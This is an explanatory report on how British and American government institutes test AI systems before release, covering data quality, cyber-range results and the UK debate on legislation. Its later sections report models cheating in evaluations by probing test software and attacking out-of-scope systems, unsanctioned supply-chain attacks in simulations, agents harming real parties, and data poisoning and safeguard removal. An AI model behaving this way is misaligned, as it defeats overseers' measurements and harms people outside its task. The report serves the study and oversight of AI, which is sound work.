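# Government evaluation of AI safety and data quality before deployment

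## What a government evaluates before an AI system is released

Pre-deployment evaluation is any examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) system completed before the system reaches its intended users. The company that built the system, a private auditor or a state body may carry it out. Several governments have become involved since late 2023. Some run their own tests, and others require developers to test their products or document the data that went into them. An evaluation may cover the model, which is the trained network alone, or the system, which is the model together with its tools, safeguards, instructions and setting. The results can differ, because a model that would explain how to break into a computer may be part of a system that blocks the question.

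### Safety, data quality and risk

Governments evaluate whether the system is dangerous or unreliable, whether the developer built it from sound data, and how likely and how severe harm is in its intended use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. A reliable system consistently does its job under the conditions its designers planned for. In the report's glossary, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Data quality is a looser term for how far training data are lawful, accurate, representative of the intended use, and free of harmful or tampered content.

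Suppose a city council wants a chatbot that tells residents which housing benefits they can claim. Testers spend a week trying to make it misbehave. It refuses to draft forged payslips, does not reveal other residents' details, and answers 98 of 100 sample questions correctly, so it passes on safety. But the developer trained it on old case files, nearly all of them about people with salaried jobs, and took the sample questions from the same files. A self-employed courier with an irregular income gets confident but wrong answers. The test missed this problem because its questions had the same gap as the training data.

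Even if the developer repairs the data so that it is lawful and current and covers everybody, the chatbot can still be unsafe. For example, a resident could get it to recite its previous conversation by posing as the IT department.

A chatbot can pass evaluations of both its model and its data and still be unsuitable for a particular job. Suppose 2 in every 100 of its answers are wrong. If caseworkers use it to look up rules and check each answer, an error wastes a minute. If the council puts the same chatbot on its public website, where it handles 40,000 enquiries a month, it gives 800 wrong answers a month, and some of those tell families that they have no claim when they do.

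The same gap between a score and a risk exists for frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, described its first year of testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The paper says that evaluators need a detailed picture of how a capability would lead to harm before they can turn results into an assessment of risk. The institute's staff found, for instance, that a model's performance varies greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one kind gives little reassurance about the others.

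### What makes training data sound

To judge whether a developer obtained its data lawfully, an inspector needs the data's provenance, a record of where the data came from and what has happened to it since. Reading the data is not enough, because a resident's letter to the council, for example, looks the same whether or not she agreed to its reuse.

Developers can find and remove harmful content before training if they check for it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items in 2025, all from data it had gathered to improve its models, and removed them before training. Child safety officials complained that the company didn't say where the items came from, which may have kept police from finding perpetrators. Filtering can also make a model harder to misuse later. Bengio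 and colleagues report that removing harmful examples can protect against harmful retraining ten times as effectively as defences added later, although it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

A government also evaluates the labels, the answers attached to each example, such as "eligible" on a case file or "tumour" on a scan. A system trained on wrong labels learns wrong answers, and wrong labels in test data make its score inaccurate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faults in a test set of 500 programming problems, each of which three experts had vetted before publication. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models kept failing and found that 59.4% had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In one case, the marking software required a function whose name the problem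 never mentions. The rate does not apply to the whole set, because the audit covered only problems the model kept failing, but even if every other problem were sound, about one in six of the 500 would be faulty.

OpenAI also checked the set for leaked test questions, which researchers call contamination. It had one model prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the official solution or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, and in one case Google's model did so when given only the task's identification code. A score on a leaked test partly measures memory. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the set. The risk of leaks is also why AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log the questions it puts to their models.

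The council's case files were not representative, but whether data is representative depends on how it will be used. The same files might be good enough for a chatbot that serves only salaried staff. An inspector cannot judge representativeness without knowing the intended use.

Tampering is the hardest fault to rule out. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Earlier research assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) presents evidence that the attacker instead needs a roughly fixed number of documents. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and 250 planted documents compromised them all to a similar degree, even though the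 largest had learned from more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Frontier models are larger, so the result may not hold for them. If it does, an assurance that 99.99% of a large dataset is clean would do little to rule out poisoning.

### The stages of release

A developer's own staff are a model's first users, so the model may already be in use when it is tested before public launch. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, observe that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. The paper proposes giving evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and having them report publicly at least every quarter. Heads of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting such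 assessments.

The model then goes to selected partners, typically organisations that can use early access to find weaknesses in their own software. An American executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to "other trusted partners".

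The public usually uses a model through an app or a programming interface. The weights, the learned numbers that make up most of a model's parameters, stay on computers that the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, repair a safeguard for every user at once, or switch the model off. If releasing the model was a mistake, the damage is limited to what happens before somebody notices.

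Some developers also let anyone download a model's weights, and nobody can undo that release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it, run it privately and pass it on. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further, so an evaluator who tests it only with its safeguards in place will miss how it may behave without them.

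Testing a model with downloadable weights has to cover what others could retrain it to do. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained them to be harmful and reported that even these versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other downloadable models did about as well, which supports the usual argument for allowing such a release, that its marginal risk (the danger it adds to that of models already available) is small. Bengio and colleagues answer that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

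*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes starting the analysis before training begins, because decisions about a model's size and safety training can't be reversed once the weights are released. The gap between what a model does with safeguards and what it can do without them also grows with size. A government that holds back a closed model because of a dangerous ability may delay access to that ability by only six months to a year, since estimates put the best downloadable models that far behind the best closed ones.

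### The parts of an assessment and the roles around it

An assessment platform is the standing setup an evaluator uses to examine one AI system after another. It has six parts: access, a test set, a test environment, scoring, a report and a decision. AISI's account of its early methods describes the first five as in use and the decision mostly as a goal.

Access determines how much a tester can find. AISI asks for the version of a model that the company plans to release and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes it refuse. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further, because evaluators run two kinds of test. A capability test measures the most a model can do, whether or not it normally would, so refusals interfere with it. A safeguard test measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring protect against misuse, so these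 must be in place.

The tests include questions with known answers and longer tasks that the model must carry out alone. Specialists also probe the model freely (red teaming), and some trials compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or computing budget. AISI concedes that it is still far from being able to claim that it draws out as much ability as a motivated user might. It refines its elicitation methods on different tasks from those it scores, because using the same tasks would inflate the results.

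The test environment is the set of computers and software in which the model runs. In one common design, evaluators hide a "flag" in a target system and give the model tools to look for it. The model is scored automatically on whether it finds the flag. Open-ended answers take more work to grade. Experts write a marking scheme, another model grades the answers against it, and staff calibrate that grader using human marks. AISI compares scores with the performance of people or other models, because a score means little without a baseline.

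Time is short before a launch, so AISI designs its tests and drafts the report before the model arrives. Its lightest tier of testing is fully automated and takes one to two weeks, including the report, while the deepest can take several weeks. Basing a decision on the results requires a threshold, which is a result fixed in advance that triggers some action. AISI said it had begun work on thresholds, and thought the science was too young for any test to certify a system as safe.

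The platform involves four roles: setting the standard, testing the system, deciding whether to release it, and taking responsibility for harm. For the council's chatbot, a ministry might set the required accuracy, a university laboratory might run the tests, and the council's director might approve the release. Those three assignments don't determine who compensates the family that received the wrong advice.

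People disagree about whether governments or private auditors should test AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours private auditors, arguing that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists or match the industry's pace, and that private auditing keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution. The paper accepts that private audits need oversight to avoid becoming "compliance theater". In support of government testing, AISI cites national security expertise that private testers lack.

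Being able to test an AI system, however, does not give a government power over its release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and finds that almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its results. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

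Responsibility for harm is even less clear. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the first international AI Safety Summit, calls safety a shared responsibility but does not specify who pays when something goes wrong. Under the statement, developers devise and conduct tests, deployers and users ensure safe use, and governments oversee the overall framework.

### From Bletchley to 2026

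That summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union joined AI companies for the session on testing, but China did not take part in it. The UK government described the result as agreement on "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. That is rather stronger than the session's own statement, in which governments mostly "plan" to invest and collaborate. Britain launched its institute at the summit, and the United States soon had a counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

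Early testing returned to American policy in 2026, with an emphasis on security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order, number 14409, as voluntary review that stops short of licensing. The White House finalised the details in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing that month. In October the American government and several leading companies instead issued a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) welcomes as a step towards self-regulation. The American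 government had also asked developers not to show new models to the British institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that it dropped this request in October.

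## Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

AISI and CAISI test models that companies choose to share with them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot legally require a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. CAISI works under agreements it negotiates with each company. Neither institute licenses models, so the effect of a test depends largely on what the developer does with the findings.

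### Choosing a model and planning the test

In its first year, the AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on testing frontier models, according to its 2024 account of its methods. It identified them roughly by the computing power used to train them, since models trained with more tend to be more capable. AISI admitted that this could miss some dangerous systems. A small model trained only on biological data, for example, might need little computing power and still worry a biosecurity expert. The institute also wanted to test some models more than once, because a developer can add web search or other tools to a released model, and outsiders can find new ways to draw out more of its capabilities.

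Once a company agrees to a test, it gives AISI access to the model, ideally including the helpful-only version. AISI also asks for regular conversations with the company's own testers, who know which prompting methods work on the model and can share internal results for comparison. Within the institute, only staff who need to know about a test have access to it, and they use code names for the company and the exercise. Because the final version of a model often arrives late, AISI has considered doing most of its work on a "proxy", an earlier version that resembles the one the company will release. In 2024 it had no settled way to decide how similar the two versions must be.

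The next step is risk modelling, which means working out how a capability could lead to harm. Suppose the concern is that someone with little technical skill could use a model to break into a hospital's computers. AISI would map the stages of such an attack and identify where a model could help. The test prompts should resemble what that person would write, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. An expert's prompts would draw out help that a beginner wouldn't know to ask for. The tests also need to cover every stage, because a model's ability varies widely from one cyber task to another. When testing the harmful act itself would be dangerous, AISI uses a safer task instead, and then needs evidence that success at the safer task predicts success at the harmful one.

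### Four kinds of test

Automated tests measure whether a model can give instructions, solve problems and coach a user in some field. AISI can run many of them, so they cover a large share of the capabilities that worry it. But most people don't use a chatbot the way these tests do, by sending it hundreds of exam questions, and AISI advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated results alone.

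Agent tests are longer automated tests. The evaluator gives the model tools, a prompting procedure and a way to recover from errors, then leaves it to finish a task with many steps.

In expert red teaming, some specialists work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime. Others start from a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model gets. These tests give AISI a detailed picture of a few areas, but the specialists usually try each scenario only once, so one lucky or unlucky conversation can decide the result.

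Human uplift studies come closest of the four kinds of test to measuring risk, because they show whether a person can do more with the model than with a search engine alone. Because these studies are slow and hard to design, AISI uses them to interpret the quicker, simpler tests. If a study finds that novices start to benefit from models above a certain score on an automated test, AISI can watch for later models that exceed that score.

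In 2024 AISI was piloting a scheme that arranged these tests in three tiers:

| Tier | What AISI does | What triggers it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests only | The starting point for a quick check | A few days of testing; one to two weeks with checks and report |
| Standard | Custom elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | A relevant rise in capability in the light tests | One to two weeks |
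| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes a human uplift study | A large jump in capability, or worrying results at the standard tier | Several weeks |

The scheme saves effort, but it relies on the light tests to decide which models are tested further, and those tests are the least accurate and involve the least elicitation. A model that does badly on them because of poor prompting may never reach the tier that would reveal its ability. AISI listed this as an open question.

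When AISI uses people as the baseline, it has to choose them carefully. Beating volunteers who have an hour, no internet and no reason to try hard is weaker evidence of a model's ability than beating motivated specialists. The right comparison depends on the risk model, so if the concern is a novice attacker, AISI should compare the AI model with novices.

AISI prefers to give partial credit when it scores the results. Counting completed steps shows how close the next model is to passing a test that every current model fails, which a pass-or-fail score would not show.

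### Inspect and the methods still in use

AISI writes its tests in Inspect, software it published in April 2024 for anyone to use. Inspect supplies the parts that most tests share: it prompts the model, continues a conversation over many turns, connects the model to tools and has another model grade the answers. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for running agents in isolated environments, and Inspect Scout, which analyses records of what an agent did. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Shared software makes it easier for one evaluator to repeat another's test, provided the tasks are not secret.

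Most of the 2024 methods are still in use. *Updates on AISI's work*, which lists the AI Security Institute's publications up to October 2026, includes automated and agent tests of cyber ability throughout that year. AISI's red teams now also attack the monitoring systems that companies run internally. Its recent published research with human participants includes work on persuasion and a pilot study of workplace productivity. It is less clear what happened to the three tiers. AISI called them an "ideal end state" in 2024 but does not mention them in either of its 2026 accounts of testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

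AISI now also tests how models behave when nobody has asked them to cause harm. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. Such attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. The institute has also found that models cheat in its cyber tests, and it tightened its security after agents in a routine test acted against real people and organisations.

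### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well it could carry out cyber attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two parts. The first tested particular skills in isolation, using tasks with hidden flags at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

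Real attacks require an intruder to combine many such skills, so the second part used cyber ranges, simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

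Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. By a standard calculation, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The exact rate may matter little to an attacker who can run the model ten times and needs to succeed once, if failed attempts have no consequences. They had none in AISI's range, which had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

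AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once someone had directed it to and given it network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The results also do not give the probability of a real attack, which depends in addition on how many people want to carry one out, how they get into the network, and whether the released product's safeguards stop them.

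The model's failure to complete "Cooling Tower", a range that imitates the computers controlling industrial machinery, was harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that this did not show the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computing in the range. Later results supported this warning. In May 2026 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model, produced by further training, solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

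An earlier checkpoint is an imperfect proxy for the released model because the developer can keep training the model after the test without changing its name. The evaluator's result applies only to the version tested, and the public may get a more capable one.

AISI also estimates how quickly cyber ability is growing, using the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes an expert, that a model completes with a given probability. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes and resemble those in its test suite. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, a factor of about 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview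 and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

The direction of this trend is better supported than the exact figures. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the suite can no longer measure the limit of the model's ability. AISI also capped the computing budget to keep models comparable, which understates what they can do. But leaving out any single model from the data before Mythos Preview still gave a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. AISI said it was too early to tell whether the two newest models had begun a faster trend.

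### CAISI's agreements and tests

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers, which began when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the American institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

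On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the institute had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's directives. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST did not list the evaluations or give their results. The agreements also cover testing after release, and it is unclear how many of the evaluations came before release.

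Developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none, for the same reason that AISI wants a helpful-only version. Experts from other parts of government can take part in the testing, and they give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) task force, whose founding members came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where outsiders can check little of the work. The June 2026 executive order has since made classified testing more important.

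CAISI has published more about Chinese models. It does not need a developer's agreement to test a model that anyone can use, and a published comparison shows the American government how far ahead American companies are. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI tested it on cyber tasks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but that it was behind the leading American models and only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model CAISI had tested earlier.

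The two institutes jointly assessed Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, a step that cannot be reversed, by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, after the public could use the model but before the planned date for publishing the weights.

One test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model tries to build a working attack from a known flaw in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The final and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never reached this stage, while the most capable models reached it in an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2,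 which had been the downloadable model with the strongest cyber capabilities in June.

The other test was The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in 10 attempts. That one success put it in the category AISI had assigned to Mythos Preview three months earlier, for models able to attack small, weakly defended company networks when given access. By then four publicly released closed models had also completed the attack, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

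The institutes also place models on a single scale of cyber ability, using a method inspired by exam statistics that accounts for differences in task difficulty. A gap of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the other models' because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

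The assessment measures capability well, but it does not measure how much each product helps an attacker in practice, so it does not show that Kimi K3 was less dangerous than its American rivals. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, to measure the most they could do, but the public gets them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal choosing between the public versions might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

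Downloadable models are also catching up with closed ones. In July 2026 AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber abilities were four to seven months behind those of closed models. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

### Training data and other omissions

Neither institute routinely inspects a model's training data. AISI did not list training data among the things it asked developers for in 2024, and NIST does not mention it when announcing CAISI's agreements, which concern national security capabilities and risks.

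The institutes test for dangerous abilities because a government needs to know if a model can take over a network, whether or not the developer obtained its data lawfully. But these tests would miss the gap in the case files behind the council's housing chatbot, and they would reveal little about copyright, personal data or whether the labels were correct. They could also miss planted material if the model behaves normally until it meets the attacker's trigger.

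AISI does research training data. It worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on the experiments in which 250 documents were enough to poison a model. In October 2026 it reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training could undo it. Such research shows what an inspector should look for, but it doesn't show the government what is in any particular company's data.

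The government chose to leave bias outside AISI's main work. When it renamed the institute in February 2025, a ministerial statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), said AISI would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The statement explained that the institute's work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as discrimination, and that other parts of the department would deal with these.

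### Why passing a test is not a certificate

In 2024, AISI called the science too young for certification, meaning that the institute's evaluations could not confidently show that a particular system was safe. It still thought independent tests were valuable because governments could use them to check companies' claims and spot new dangers, and developers could use them to repair safeguards.

A capability test can show that a model has an ability more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. Mythos Preview took control of the simulated network, which proved that it could. Its failure at Cooling Tower is harder to interpret, because the cause might have been the model, the prompts, the computing budget or an obstacle unrelated to industrial machinery. Certifying a model as safe because it lacks dangerous abilities would mean relying on failures like this one. The certificate would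 also have to cover every serious way the model could cause harm, although testers have a few weeks with it and users may have years.

AISI has worked on a more modest alternative, the safety case, in which a developer makes a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 it published a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to carry out dangerous cyber attacks. The Mythos Preview results make that argument much harder to make for the strongest models. Their developers have to argue instead that safeguards will prevent misuse, and that argument can be no stronger than the tests of those safeguards. AISI published an example of such a case in May 2025.

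By late 2026 AISI was no more confident. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a 29 November letter in which the institute's leaders told the prime minister that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

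Others think governments should require independent testing anyway. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Metreweli compared this with the safety assessment of aircraft and medicines. The comparison has some force, since regulators approve medicines without proving them harmless. But patients in a drug trial can resemble the people who will later take the drug, whereas people attacking an AI system look for inputs that testers missed. This difference is a reason to doubt a safety certificate, but a much weaker reason to let companies refuse a test, because a law could require access and publication without asking AISI to declare anything safe.

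### The British argument about legislation

In February 2024, before Labour came to power in Britain, Peter Kyle, later technology secretary, said that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share their test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a parliamentary committee found in 2024 that, under the voluntary system, the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release.

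After winning the election, Labour agreed in its reply to that committee that AI needed its own legislation. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and said it would put the institute on a statutory footing. The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with companies. The change would not necessarily have given AISI any power over them, because Parliament can establish a body in law without letting it demand access to models.

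The promise then faded. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The government's legislative programme of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The voluntary system seemed to be working at the time, and a minister told Parliament that month that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

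That confidence suffered in the autumn, when an American request to developers interrupted AISI's early access for 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, argues that legislation is necessary. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right to test models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of any power to halt a deployment. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe. It also recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

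Prime Minister Andy Burnham has so far preferred an international agreement. On 30 November he told MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks, perhaps by working inside the laboratories. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) offers companies AISI's help with independent evaluation but does not oblige them to take it. It also mentions another £500 million for purposes including frontier testing, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's own budget is £80 million a year. Metreweli compared that with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year, about 25,000 times as much.

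On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law requiring independent tests. Business Quarter reports the argument that American and Chinese companies build the frontier models, so a law in Britain alone would do little to restrain them and could leave the country without the technology it needs to defend itself. The strength of this objection depends on what the law would require. If AISI already sees nearly every frontier model before release, a duty to provide access would add little to a developer's costs, and few companies would give up the British market to avoid it. But companies may cooperate now partly because AISI cannot block releases, and they might share less with it if it could.

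Burnham wants countries to agree on common safeguards, including independent checks, in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. His government has said that AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

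## What can go wrong in a government's test

Even if AISI had a legal right to test models, it would still have to work out what its results mean. The same model can get very different scores depending on how long the evaluator lets it work, and it can get a high score by breaking the rules. AISI itself published much of the evidence of these problems in 2026, including a report on a test that went badly wrong.

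### Too little computing budget

An AI agent works by producing text, and evaluators stop it after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words). This limit keeps the test affordable, and it did little harm while most agents got stuck early, because extra tokens would not have helped them.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this changed with the models released from about November 2025. AISI and Irregular, a security company, both raised their usual token limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose above 10 million. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds four points, the next four points require another 2 million tokens, and the four after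 that require another 4 million.

A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

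The token limit therefore affects the time horizon, AISI's measure of how long a task a model can complete. With the 2.5-million-token limit AISI used for its earlier estimates, the best models could do two-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours, though that figure is rough because the longest task in the suite AISI described in May takes 12 hours. AISI also found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, a trend 60% steeper would double it about every three months.

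A government that sets a danger threshold could easily misjudge whether a model crosses it if the test uses a small token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An attacker could afford the larger budget, since the average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. The evaluator has to pay for many tasks and repeated attempts, but 100 tasks tried ten times each would cost only about $10,000 at the average price.

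A larger token budget doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

AISI now tests models at several computing budgets and reports a curve instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the last score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing older and newer models at the same budgets across a wide range, because newer models gain more from extra computing and a single low limit hides some of their lead.

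### Cheating

AISI's cyber tasks require a model to hack, but only within a defined scope and set of rules. The institute says a model cheats when it goes outside the scope or breaks a rule to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, reports that all five models it covers tried to cheat in some runs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview, or about 67 and 37 of the 475 runs per model reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's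 *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The true rates may be higher, because AISI searched the records with another AI model, which can miss cases. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, so AISI thinks training methods have a large influence.

Cheating can make a score too high or too low. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, solves 40 tasks properly and gets the flag by cheating in another 14. If nobody notices, it scores 54%. An evaluator who counts the 14 as failures gives it 40%, which may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly if the shortcut had not been there. Leaving the 14 out gives 40 of 86, or about 47%, but that is a fair estimate only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks.

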